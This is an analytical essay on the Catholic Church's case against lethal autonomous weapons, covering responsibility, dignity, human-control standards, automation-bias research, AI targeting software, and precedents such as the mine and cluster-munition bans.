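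In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin himself preferred a moratorium to a ban. His moratorium would end when researchers had shown that the robots protect civilians better than soldiers do. The Holy See's would last until states concluded a treaty, regardless of any test results.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A court could try a human pilot for war crimes for doing this. Sparrow asked who could be held responsible when there was no pilot.

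The programmers may have warned the army that the system could make such mistakes, and they did not foresee this one, because the system learns from experience. The commander ordered the mission but did not control what the aircraft did during it. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that it would be unfair to hold any of them responsible. He also held that a war is fought justly only if someone can answer for each death, since that is the least that people owe to the enemies they kill, and that armies should therefore not use such weapons. He compared them to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control but are too immature to bear full responsibility.

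Marcus Schulzke (2013) replied, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility*, that armies already divide blame among the people who contributed to an outcome. A commander can be at fault for sending a machine into a town it was never suited to, and an official for buying it. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compared weapons with bridges. Engineers build a bridge to a certain tolerance, and if a freak flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is to blame for the deaths. People accept this as long as someone set the tolerance responsibly. On this view, a death that is nobody's fault can be a misfortune rather than an injustice.

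The bridge comparison is useful, but people who risk their lives on a bridge also benefit from it, while a civilian in an enemy city gets nothing in return for the risk and had no say in setting the tolerance. Simpson and Müller are more convincing when they argue that whoever sets the tolerance must answer for it. If an army knows that its drone misidentifies one person in a thousand and deploys it anyway, someone is to blame for those errors.

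Sparrow's responsibility gap is widest for a machine that learns in the field and does things nobody predicted, which is close to the "innovative" weapon in the Holy See's 2015 paper. It is much narrower for the Harpy, whose crew knows what the drone searches for and where. If the drone dives on a radar that the crew should have known was on a hospital roof, a court can ask why they launched it there. The responsibility argument alone would therefore justify banning only those autonomous weapons whose behaviour the users cannot adequately foresee.

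States have tried to close the rest of the gap with rules. The draft under discussion in March 2026 recognized that nobody can transfer responsibility and accountability to machines, which Stop Killer Robots welcomed in *Box V* (2026). In WP.10, the Holy See similarly asked that specific people be required to answer for the decisions, according to *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026), a summary of the paper on the Polish Catholic site PCh24.pl.

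A rule can make an officer legally liable without making the officer deserve the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the passengers. In a complex automated system, the nearest human can protect everyone else by taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The Holy See appears to have seen this danger. PCh24.pl reports that it warned in WP.10 that heavy reliance on automated assessments can weaken a person's independent judgement, even if that person formally supervises the system. An officer can satisfy a rule that somebody must be responsible by approving whatever the screen shows, without making any judgement.

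An army can answer Sparrow by giving a person enough knowledge of the attack and power over it to deserve the blame, or by doing without the weapon. The first answer is a demand for human control. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes Leo's version of that demand, that no one may delegate lethal force to "opaque or automated processes".

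### Whether a machine wrongs the person it kills

George Orwell fought in the Spanish Civil War and later described an enemy soldier who ran along a trench in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He wrote that he had come to shoot at fascists, but a man holding up his trousers was visibly a "fellow-creature". The law of war would have allowed the shot, and an autonomous drone would have fired if the man matched its target profile. Michael Walzer collected this and similar stories in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), and they illustrate what Leo means by recognizing the other as a person.

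Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, brought the dignity argument into the diplomatic debate with a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He developed it in a 2016 chapter, *Autonomous weapons systems: living a dignified life and dying a dignified death*. The argument is that a person can at least hope for mercy from a human enemy, but has no one to appeal to when facing a machine that registers him only as a set of readings. The Holy See similarly objects to turning victims into data. A writer on the ICRC's law and policy blog described lives ending without anyone realizing "the weight of the decision".

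Not all philosophers find this convincing. Dieter Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, argued that weapons with human crews can violate dignity just as badly. A family under a bomber gets no more consideration as individuals than a family under an autonomous drone, and its members probably do not care which it is. Soldiers can also be cruel as well as merciful. A machine would not have spared Orwell's soldier, but it would not torture a prisoner or burn a village in revenge either. Many civilians in a war zone would surely rather face a machine than soldiers if the machine were half as likely to kill them by mistake.

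Amanda Sharkey (2019), who opposes the weapons, reviewed the debate in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*. She found that "dignity" has too many meanings to support a ban by itself and advised campaigners to use it alongside other arguments.

Sparrow returned to the subject with a better argument in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He conceded that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings was stronger than critics had admitted. But he argued that even enemies owe each other a minimal respect, which requires a relationship between the killer and the person killed. Handing the killing to a machine denies that relationship and so treats the enemy with contempt, whatever the victim feels or prefers. Similarly, most people think it wrong to desecrate a corpse because of the attitude the act expresses, although the dead person suffers nothing.

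Sparrow recognized that what an act expresses depends partly on convention. Some peoples have burned their dead to honour them, while others thought it an outrage. If the contempt in autonomous killing depends on shared understanding, then public attitudes are evidence that the contempt exists. The Holy See appealed to such evidence in August 2024, when Balestrero spoke of an "ever-growing 'conscience publique'" about AI weapons. The phrase echoes the Martens Clause, which the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899. The clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty covers their case.

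UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric have since used similar language. In a joint statement in August 2026, they warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*).

Public opposition to these weapons may be less firm. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) reported two survey experiments on Americans. Respondents became significantly more willing to develop the weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing still to support them when the weapons would protect American troops. Governments make their decisions in those circumstances. His results make public conscience a weak foundation for a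 rule meant to hold in wartime, though they do not show that the weapons are acceptable.

The Holy See has another dignity argument that these objections do not affect. Balestrero quoted Francis as saying that people must keep control over the choices of AI programs because "human dignity itself depends on it". This dignity is everyone's, including that of the people who would hand over the decision. On this view, a society that lets software choose whom to kill gives up something that makes its members responsible adults, regardless of who dies or whether the victims notice any difference. The claim is hard to test and harder to put into a treaty.

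### Mines and artillery

One objection is that if a killing is permissible only when someone has considered the particular victim, then most of modern warfare has been impermissible for more than a century, and autonomous weapons are nothing new. A gunner who shells a trench fifteen kilometres away never sees the men in it, so he cannot recognize any of them as a person or show mercy to an individual, and a landmine kills without a gunner.

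The Holy See accepts the comparison with mines. In October 2025 it told the UN that anti-personnel mines are incompatible with the principles of humanity because anyone can set them off, "especially innocent civilians", and that "the same concern" applied to every weapon that operates without meaningful human control. The comparison therefore weakens the case for autonomous weapons unless their defender is also willing to defend mines. A defender could correctly answer that a drone with a good camera is far more discriminating than a pressure plate, but indiscriminate killing is not the Holy See's only complaint.

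Artillery is a harder case for the Holy See, which has not asked states to ban it. The best reply is that a person decides on each particular artillery attack. An officer looks at a map or a drone feed, judges that these soldiers in this trench are a lawful target now, and considers who else is nearby. The shells arrive within a minute or so, before much can change. A loitering drone may kill hours after the officer's decision. By then a market may have opened or a unit may have surrendered, and the drone may be far from anything the officer had in mind.

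This reply permits artillery, but it weakens the argument. It requires the officer to judge an attack in known circumstances rather than each victim as a person, and an officer can know the circumstances more or less well. In this respect, a drone that searches one field for five minutes is closer to a shell than to a mine. If the officer has just seen that only enemy soldiers are in the field, it is hard to explain why the shell is allowed and the drone is not.

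The Holy See could fall back on dignity and argue that the shell destroys an area that a person chose, whereas the drone sorts through the people in the area and picks one. WP.10's specific prohibition on systems that "target human beings" makes more sense if the concern is dignity rather than control. But some people will think that destroying a field indiscriminately is a greater insult to the people in it, and it is certainly more dangerous to them.

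### Making war easier to start

The threshold argument is about political leaders, who must consider before going to war how many of their own troops will die and whether voters will accept it. Using machines reduces those deaths, so some wars that leaders would have avoided become attractive. That is one way to understand Leo's remark in §197 that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible". In WP.10, as quoted by Catholic World Report, the Holy See adds that people at war need to keep a "consciousness of the fragility and misery of human nature".

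Better performance would make this problem worse. If Arkin's robots worked as he hoped and killed few civilians, a government would find it even easier to go to war, because fewer of its own soldiers would die and there would be less outrage abroad.

Strawser made the main objection in *Moral Predators* (2010), an article on remotely piloted drones. He argued that if a mission is just, a commander has a duty not to expose soldiers to risks that don't help the mission. Nobody proposes taking away soldiers' body armour to make leaders think harder before going to war. Some wars also ought to be easier to start. Governments that watched the 1994 genocide in Rwanda might have intervened if they could have done so without losing troops.

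His article also shows that the argument applies beyond autonomous weapons, since piloted drones and cruise missiles lower the threshold for war in much the same way. The Holy See itself complained, in its statement to the Disarmament Commission, that "remote control systems" had already weakened people's sense of the devastation and of their own responsibility. A drone that attacks only other drones would lower the threshold too, without targeting any human being. So the argument supports general restraint in building weapons that fight at no risk to their owners, but it gives little reason to single out the ones that select people as targets.

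Autonomy makes a difference in one way, by reducing the number of people who could refuse an order. A remote-controlled force still needs operators, so a ruler who wants to fire on a crowd has to find people willing to do it, and an army of thousands can mutiny or leak its orders to the press. A ruler with enough autonomous weapons would need only a few technicians. This is a strong reason for concern, though it is more about dictatorship than about the errors or indignities of any particular strike.

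Nobody has good evidence on how large these effects are. States have used armed drones for more than twenty years, but it is difficult to say which drone strikes would otherwise have been carried out by pilots or ground troops and which would not have happened at all.

### The dispute over "just war"

Leo's encyclical also makes a claim about war in general that drew more attention than his argument about machines. Augustine and Thomas Aquinas laid the foundations of just war theory, which sets conditions for going to war and for fighting it. The Catechism still lists conditions for military self-defence, which it calls the traditional elements of the "just war" doctrine. The aggressor's damage must be lasting, grave and certain, other means must have proved impractical or ineffective, there must be serious prospects of success, and the use of arms must not cause worse evils than it removes.

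In §192 Leo calls just war theory "outdated" and complains that people have "all too often" used it to justify any kind of war. He makes an exception for "self-defense in the strictest sense", as Angelus News (2026) reported. According to Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026), he had already clashed with the White House over the war with Iran and over its use of religion to justify conflict, though he did not name President Trump.

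It is not clear how much of the just war tradition Leo meant to abandon. If a country may still defend itself, someone has to apply the old conditions and decide what counts as defence, whether it has a chance of success and how much destruction it can justify. On this reading, Leo rejects the term "just war" and its overuse, and accepts defence as the only just cause. That would be a small change, because the Catechism's list already concerns defence. He also presents the point as something to "reaffirm", and Pope Francis had written in *Fratelli Tutti* (2020) that it was very difficult nowadays to invoke the traditional criteria for a just war.

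Others read the sentence literally. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who presented the encyclical in Sofia in the week of the Geneva conference, said that the pope considers the theory superseded, according to InfoVaticana. Czerny's reading carries some weight because he is a senior Vatican official, but the narrower reading fits the text better. He does not account for the exception for self-defence, and a theory with that exception needs a source of criteria.

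The argument against autonomous weapons works on either reading, because none of its steps refers to the reasons for a war. Just war theorists have long separated the right to go to war from the rules for fighting it, and humanitarian law binds both sides equally, whichever is in the right. In WP.10 the Holy See kept to that law and did not address the dispute between the two readings. This was sensible diplomacy, since many of the governments it hoped to persuade, and many Catholic officers, still think in terms of just wars.

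Some Catholics reach this conclusion from just war theory, which Leo calls outdated. The thinkers quoted in *To Catholic thinkers, Pentagon's AI demands violate 'human dignity'* argued that a violent act can meet the conditions of a just war only if a human being has made "a particular judgment" about it. They also doubted that massed attacks by fully autonomous drones should count as war. Distinction and proportionality come partly from the same tradition, so rejecting all of it, including its rules for fighting, would leave fewer arguments against autonomous weapons.

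The exception for self-defence leads to the most difficult practical case. Suppose a small country is resisting an invasion and the invader jams its radio links, so its pilots lose contact with their drones in the last kilometre before the target. Letting the drones finish the attack by themselves could save towns and lives. Leo allows that country to fight, but under §198 it may not let a machine choose whom to kill, even if it loses ground as a result. The law of war has always placed such limits on defenders. Soldiers whose country has been invaded may not poison wells or shoot prisoners, and the Holy See would add the ban on machines choosing whom to kill to those prohibitions.

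## What human control of force requires

A ban that depends on human control needs a way to tell whether a person is in control. Leo XIV gives his tests in §§199 and 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. They are general, so a military lawyer would have to work out how they apply to a particular strike.

### The tests in the encyclical

In §199 Leo sets three criteria for the military use of AI: an identifiable person must be responsible, people must have time to judge, and those who use force must protect civilians.

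He adds three requirements in §200. First, people must be able to reconstruct a decision afterward and trace it to someone. The American bishops' *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026) summarizes this as accountability to a human person with "a clear chain of responsibility". Second, lethal force "cannot be delegated to opaque or automated processes", as Human Rights Watch quotes him. Third, states must build a shared framework to restrain the arms race and protect civilians and infrastructure.

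Leo's second requirement rules out both automated and opaque processes. An automated process acts without anyone's approval. An opaque one may wait for approval, but the person who gives it cannot see why the machine reached its result. Human approval of every strike would therefore not be enough for Leo.

He says that control must be "effective, self-aware and responsible" to be enough. Control is presumably effective if the person can change what happens, and responsible if the person can fairly be held accountable for it. "Self-aware" suggests that the people in control must know they are deciding whether to kill someone, which is easy to forget when the decision is one of many in a queue.

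A government could meet most of these tests alone, through its own rules and training, but it needs other governments to build a shared framework. When Leo presented the encyclical, he warned of weapons "practically beyond human reach to govern effectively", as JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons* reported. His warning concerns whether governments can control the technology at all, as well as whether an operator can control one drone.

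### One strike, from training to impact

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) calls the attack the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians. The drone was part of a group that developers had trained to find fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. The operators had no control over the group once it was on its way. The drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside people running for shelter.

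Balthasar (2026) argues in *Why ‘human control’ over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds* that oversight has to extend beyond the moment of attack to a weapon's whole life. In a strike like this one, at least four groups of people could have exercised control.

The developers acted first, choosing what the software would look for, how closely an object had to match, and whether anyone could call the drone back. Developers have lost control if they cannot say what the software will mistake for a target where an army will use it. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. Civilians keep canisters in garages and farmyards, so if he is right, the worst mistake was in the target profile, and better flying would not have corrected it.

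Next, a commander has to authorise the attack. The ICRC holds that humanitarian law requires "context-specific human assessments", which means judging this target, in this place, at this time. For example, before sending drones to a petrol station, a commander should know whether it is open, where people nearby will run when the sirens start, and how the drones tend to fail. A commander who signs an order covering a larger area or a longer period than anyone can keep track of has given up control.

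The launch crew may be the last people with any power over the weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers. People chose the area and AI identified the targets. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If only enemy soldiers were in the area, the crew had roughly as much control as a gunner has over a shell. They would have lost that control as soon as a farmer or a medic could walk in unseen.

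Finally, someone may be able to abort the attack. That person needs a working radio link, a current picture of the target, the authority to stop the attack and enough time. Suppose a drone flies at 40 metres per second. The video takes one second to arrive, the operator needs ten seconds to see that something is wrong, and the order takes four more to send and carry out. The drone covers 600 metres in that time, so the operator cannot stop it in response to anything that happens within the last 600 metres. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons may strike soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. In this example, the operator could not save a soldier who drops his rifle to surrender when the drone is 500 metres away.

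Designers can make a drone turn away whenever it loses its link to the operator, so that control fails safely and jamming stops the attack. An army whose enemy jams constantly will be tempted to let its drones continue the attack without the link.

Leo requires that people be able to reconstruct the decision. Because the drone usually destroys its own memory on impact, investigators would need a record saved elsewhere beforehand, showing the software version, the match score, and what the approving officer saw and for how long. A jammed drone cannot send its part of that record. Even a complete record would show which image produced which score, but seldom why the neural network produced it. Investigators could still reconstruct what the people did, which is most of what a chain of responsibility depends on.

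### Sixty targets an hour

Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour, and one operator must approve or reject each before a crew attacks it. She has one minute for each proposal and sees 480 in an eight-hour shift. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, 24 of those proposals are wrong.

In the minute she has for each strike, the operator has to confirm the software's identification and assess distinction and proportionality. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can do 12 an hour. The army then has to use five operators, accept 12 strikes an hour, or let her approve the other 48 without checking them.

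Formally, the example meets Leo's criterion of personal responsibility, because her name is on every approval. But the officer who set the pace made most of the errors likely, and may not be named anywhere. Blaming her alone would make her one of Elish's moral crumple zones.

She does not have time to judge most of these targets. No fixed number of seconds would settle how much time a person needs to judge. A minute may be plenty for a warship's crew watching a missile approach over empty sea, but an officer deciding whether a man in an apartment block is a fighter may need more than an hour.

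When an operator has one minute to review a proposed target, whether she protects civilians depends heavily on what happens if she doesn't answer in time. If the proposal lapses, her doubts protect people, though the army loses targets. Her doubts don't protect anyone if the proposal goes ahead without her answer, or if her superiors reprimand her for falling behind.

A person approves every strike, yet the arrangement clearly fails one criterion and may well fail the other two. An army could measure how badly it fails by adapting a test from airport security, where images of fictional guns and knives are projected into X-ray scans of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. Commanders could mix ten strike proposals they know to be wrong into each shift, with a safeguard against anyone acting on them. If the operator approves nine of the ten, her control is not effective, even though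 the procedure requires her approval.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than it deserves. Recent experiments give very different estimates of its strength.

The most reassuring result comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier images, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right; for trials with wrong advice, the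 researchers' adjusted estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, got much worse results from two experiments simulating drone strikes, with 135 and 423 participants. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Accuracy in those cases fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second experiment, which is worse than guessing.

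The cadets' training may explain part of the difference, but so may the tasks. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide to its features, while Holbrook's participants had only a memory of something they had seen for less than a second. People probably resist a machine better when they have something to check it against. An officer looking at a tank in a field can check the machine against what is in view, but when software has inferred from phone records that a man is a fighter, the officer may have nothing to check that against, at least within a minute.

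Expertise reduces automation bias but does not always prevent it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four, and all four had tested experts on the kind of task they normally do. But in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions misled radiologists reading mammograms, who were also experts at a familiar task. The 27 radiologists first read ten mammograms with correct suggestions, then 40 more, 12 of which came with wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, and for inexperienced readers it fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

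The ten correct suggestions at the start may have mattered most. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better targeting software would make fewer mistakes, but its operators might therefore miss more of those that remained.

These results give a rough range for the operator with 24 wrong proposals in a shift. If she accepted them as rarely as the cadets did, she would approve about two. At the very experienced radiologists' rate, she would approve about 13. Neither group was choosing targets. The cadets also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas she sees the machine's answer first, so two is probably too low.

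The effect of haste is less certain. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants relied more on a facial recognition system when they had less time, but they did not accept significantly more of its errors. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

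Hua and colleagues also found that the system alone was right 92.3 per cent of the time, while people using it were right only 78.9 per cent of the time, because they overruled correct answers as well as wrong ones. This does not undermine the Holy See's objection to machines that kill, which does not rest on their error rate. But a government that defends human approval purely as a way to reduce mistakes needs better evidence that it does reduce them.

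People defer to other people as well as to machines. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to tell real faces from synthetic ones, with guidance that was wrong half the time. On average, participants followed the wrong guidance in 17.3 of 40 cases, with no significant difference between those who thought it came from an AI and those who thought it came from people. An officer may also trust a human analyst too much, but the officer can ask the analyst to explain, and a court can question both of them.

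People seem more sceptical of machines that give openly moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Targeting software rarely provokes that reaction because it presents its output as fact, such as a location and a probability that someone is a combatant. The officer must still make a moral decision about whether to kill that person, but the decision looks like a question of identification, and people defer to machines much more readily on such questions.

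### Software that recommends targets

Armies already use such software on a large scale. Kahn and colleagues report that a unit of 20 people in the American 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the targeting performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the American command reportedly used Maven to give senior officers information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and struck thousands of targets in a short time. Cutting staff a hundredfold also leaves far fewer people who might notice that a building on the target list is a school.

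Israel used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza. According to early press reports, operators spent only seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, much of the human judgement went into setting a threshold. A commander who accepts any suggestion above 90 per cent confidence accepts that up to one in ten may be wrong, even if the software's confidence estimates are perfectly accurate. Somebody is responsible for that choice, but it is a decision about a population and involves no judgement about any individual target.

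Pilots may face the same problem. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes how a drone accompanying a fighter could rapidly give the fighter's pilot a list of targets, and how the pilot, in the rush, might not notice that a civilian aircraft had been wrongly tagged as a threat.

In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call for separate rules for AI systems that recommend targets, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover. Writing for Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, they urge states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until international rules exist. They say those rules should keep AI from being the "primary basis for life and death decisions". The ICRC is more permissive and accepts decision-support software as a tool that may even reduce harm to civilians, provided that people determine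 whether an attack is lawful.

The Holy See's principles cover more than the treaty it has requested. Leo's rule against "opaque" processes applies to the operator who has 60 targets an hour to approve, and his diplomats have warned that formal supervision can hide a loss of judgement. But the moratorium and specific prohibition they seek apply only to autonomous weapons. To close this gap, they would need to propose a rule for every weapon an army fires, such as a minimum amount of time and information for the person who approves its use.

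### Four standards for human control

Negotiators in Geneva have argued for years over which standard a treaty should contain. The table applies four of them to the same cases.

| Standard | Drone that hunts radars in a set area | Drone that hunts people | Operator with 60 targets an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holy See: "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" | Doubtful if the radar has a crew | Forbidden | Fails, though a person approves |
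| "Meaningful human control" | Allowed if the user can foresee its effects | Disputed; Article 36 wants a ban | Fails if approval is nominal |
| ICRC: prohibitions and limits | Allowed within limits | Forbidden | Outside its proposed rules for autonomous weapons |
| United States: "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Allowed | Allowed after senior review | Depends on what officials find appropriate |

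Article 36 introduced "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It later explained that this requires predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for users about the weapon and its surroundings, the ability to act in time, and accountability. This is close to what Leo asks, but the main difference is that a user can have meaningful control over an attack as a whole, by limiting where and for how long a weapon operates, without deciding on each person it kills. That is hard to reconcile with Leo's ban on delegating lethal decisions when the targets are people. The term "meaningful human control" also doesn't specify how much control is enough, which helps governments agree on it but makes it harder to enforce.

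In its June 2026 paper, the ICRC proposed prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target humans directly. For the rest, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. In August it recommended restricting these weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. A fuel canister is not one, so the rule would have excluded the target profile used in Zaporizhzhia. An inspector can check a limit of two square kilometres or thirty minutes much more easily than an officer's self-awareness. But a commander can respect every limit and still approve attacks without thinking.

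The American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can do this before launch, by choosing the weapon and the area, and nobody has to be able to recall the weapon afterward. The policy permits lethal autonomous weapons, though senior officials must review most of them before development and again before fielding. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) warns that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, which makes it harder to say which systems need that review.

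"Judgment" can nevertheless be a stricter word than "control". In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States pointed out that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little or no judgment, if the operator only pressed a button by reflex to approve the strikes the weapon recommended. Leo would agree about that operator. But under the American policy the Pentagon decides how much judgment is appropriate, and it can change that decision when a war is going badly.

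## Earlier weapons bans the Holy See supported

A treaty would be harder to relax in wartime than a national policy like the Pentagon's. The Holy See already belongs to treaties that ban four other kinds of weapon. It joined the ban on blinding lasers late and the bans on anti-personnel mines and nuclear weapons quickly, and it helped organise the ban on cluster munitions.

| Weapon and year of the ban | How states agreed it | What the Holy See did | Notable states outside |
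|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Under the Convention, by consensus | Joined on 22 July 1997 | Iran, North Korea |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | In separate talks that Canada started | Signed on 4 December 1997, ratified on 17 February 1998 | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | In separate talks that Norway started | Helped to lead; signed and ratified on 3 December 2008 | United States, Russia, China, India, Ukraine |
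| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | At a UN conference, by vote | Voted in favour; signed and ratified on 20 September 2017 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

### Blinding lasers

By 1995 engineers could build a laser that would permanently blind an enemy from more than a kilometre away. The Chinese company Norinco was advertising a portable one, and the US Army was close to buying a rifle-mounted system that could also blind people. Sweden had pressed for a ban since the 1980s, and the ICRC had asked eye doctors, psychologists and military experts what such weapons would do. Because these experts had hardly any victims to examine, their evidence was mostly a forecast that many young soldiers would go home permanently blind, with no treatment available.

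The Convention's parties adopted the ban in Vienna that October. It covers use and transfer but does not mention development or production, and it allows rangefinders and other military lasers even if they blind someone by accident. The US Army dropped its system the same month. China accepted the protocol in 1998, Russia in 1999 and the United States in 2009. No army is known to have blinded enemy troops in battle with such a weapon since.

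The Holy See cannot take much credit for the laser protocol. It was not yet a party to the Convention in 1995, and it accepted the Convention and the protocol together almost two years later.

Still, the ban on blinding lasers is the closest precedent for what the Holy See now wants, because states acted before armies had used the weapon widely. Archbishop Tomasi compared the two in 2014. Blinding lasers were easier to ban than autonomous weapons, however. Designers know whether they are building a laser to blind people, whereas governments have argued for a decade about what makes a weapon autonomous. Armies also gave up very little, since a soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot him. But a drone that can finish its attack after the enemy jams its radio link gives an army an ability it cannot easily get another way.

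### Anti-personnel mines

The harm from mines was already visible by the early 1990s, when surgeons in Cambodia, Afghanistan and Angola were amputating the legs of farmers and children years after the fighting had stopped. In May 1996 the Convention's parties tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban.

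The negotiators met in Oslo under rules that let a two-thirds vote adopt the text, so no single government could block it. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, did not get it, and stayed out. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The parties must stop using, making, storing and transferring the mines at once. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), a yearly survey by a coalition of campaign groups.

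The mine treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by how it is set off. It bans a device that detonates at a person's presence or touch, but allows the same charge if a soldier watches the path and fires it by wire. The treaty therefore already contains a simple rule of human control. It also leaves out mines that only a vehicle is meant to set off. The Holy See drew a similar line in November 2026, when it asked for a specific prohibition on autonomous systems that "target human beings". Both lines raise the same difficulty, because a weapon aimed at a vehicle can also kill the people inside.

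A group of governments that included Canada, Norway, Austria and South Africa led the talks. The Holy See supported the campaign and ratified the treaty within eleven weeks of signing it, before nearly every other state.

Of the mine ban treaty's 166 parties in 2025, 94 had officially finished destroying their stocks, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), and most of the others had never held any. Together they have destroyed more than 55 million mines. In June 2026 the UN human rights office said that at least 58 states and territories were still contaminated and that millions of mines remained in national stockpiles, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026). Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Global Rift. That total is a poor measure of whether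 the parties have kept their promises, because it isn't limited to mines and some of the devices were in the ground before the treaty existed.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bomblets. Some fail to explode on landing and, like mines, can go off later when someone disturbs them. Israel scattered roughly four million bomblets over southern Lebanon in 2006, most in the last days of the war, and people returning home found unexploded ones in orchards and gardens.

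In November 2006 the Convention's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway announced that it would hold its own talks. According to the demining charity MAG, the mine treaty inspired them. This time the Holy See helped to lead, alongside Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru in the core group that organised the negotiations. It was one of only four states to sign and ratify the treaty on the day it opened for signature in Oslo.

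The treaty exempts a munition from its ban on cluster munitions if it carries fewer than ten bomblets and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can switch itself off, and can "detect and engage a single target object". The German SMArt 155 artillery shell meets these conditions. It releases two submunitions that drift down by parachute, scan the ground with radar and infrared sensors, and fire at an armoured vehicle if they find one. Nobody chooses the vehicle, so the shell is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

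The negotiators wrote the exception because such shells leave few duds and hit few bystanders. The Holy See accepted it six years before the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons began, so it may not have seen a conflict with its beliefs. But a government could now cite a treaty the Holy See helped write to argue that a weapon that finds its own target can be acceptable if it is precise enough.

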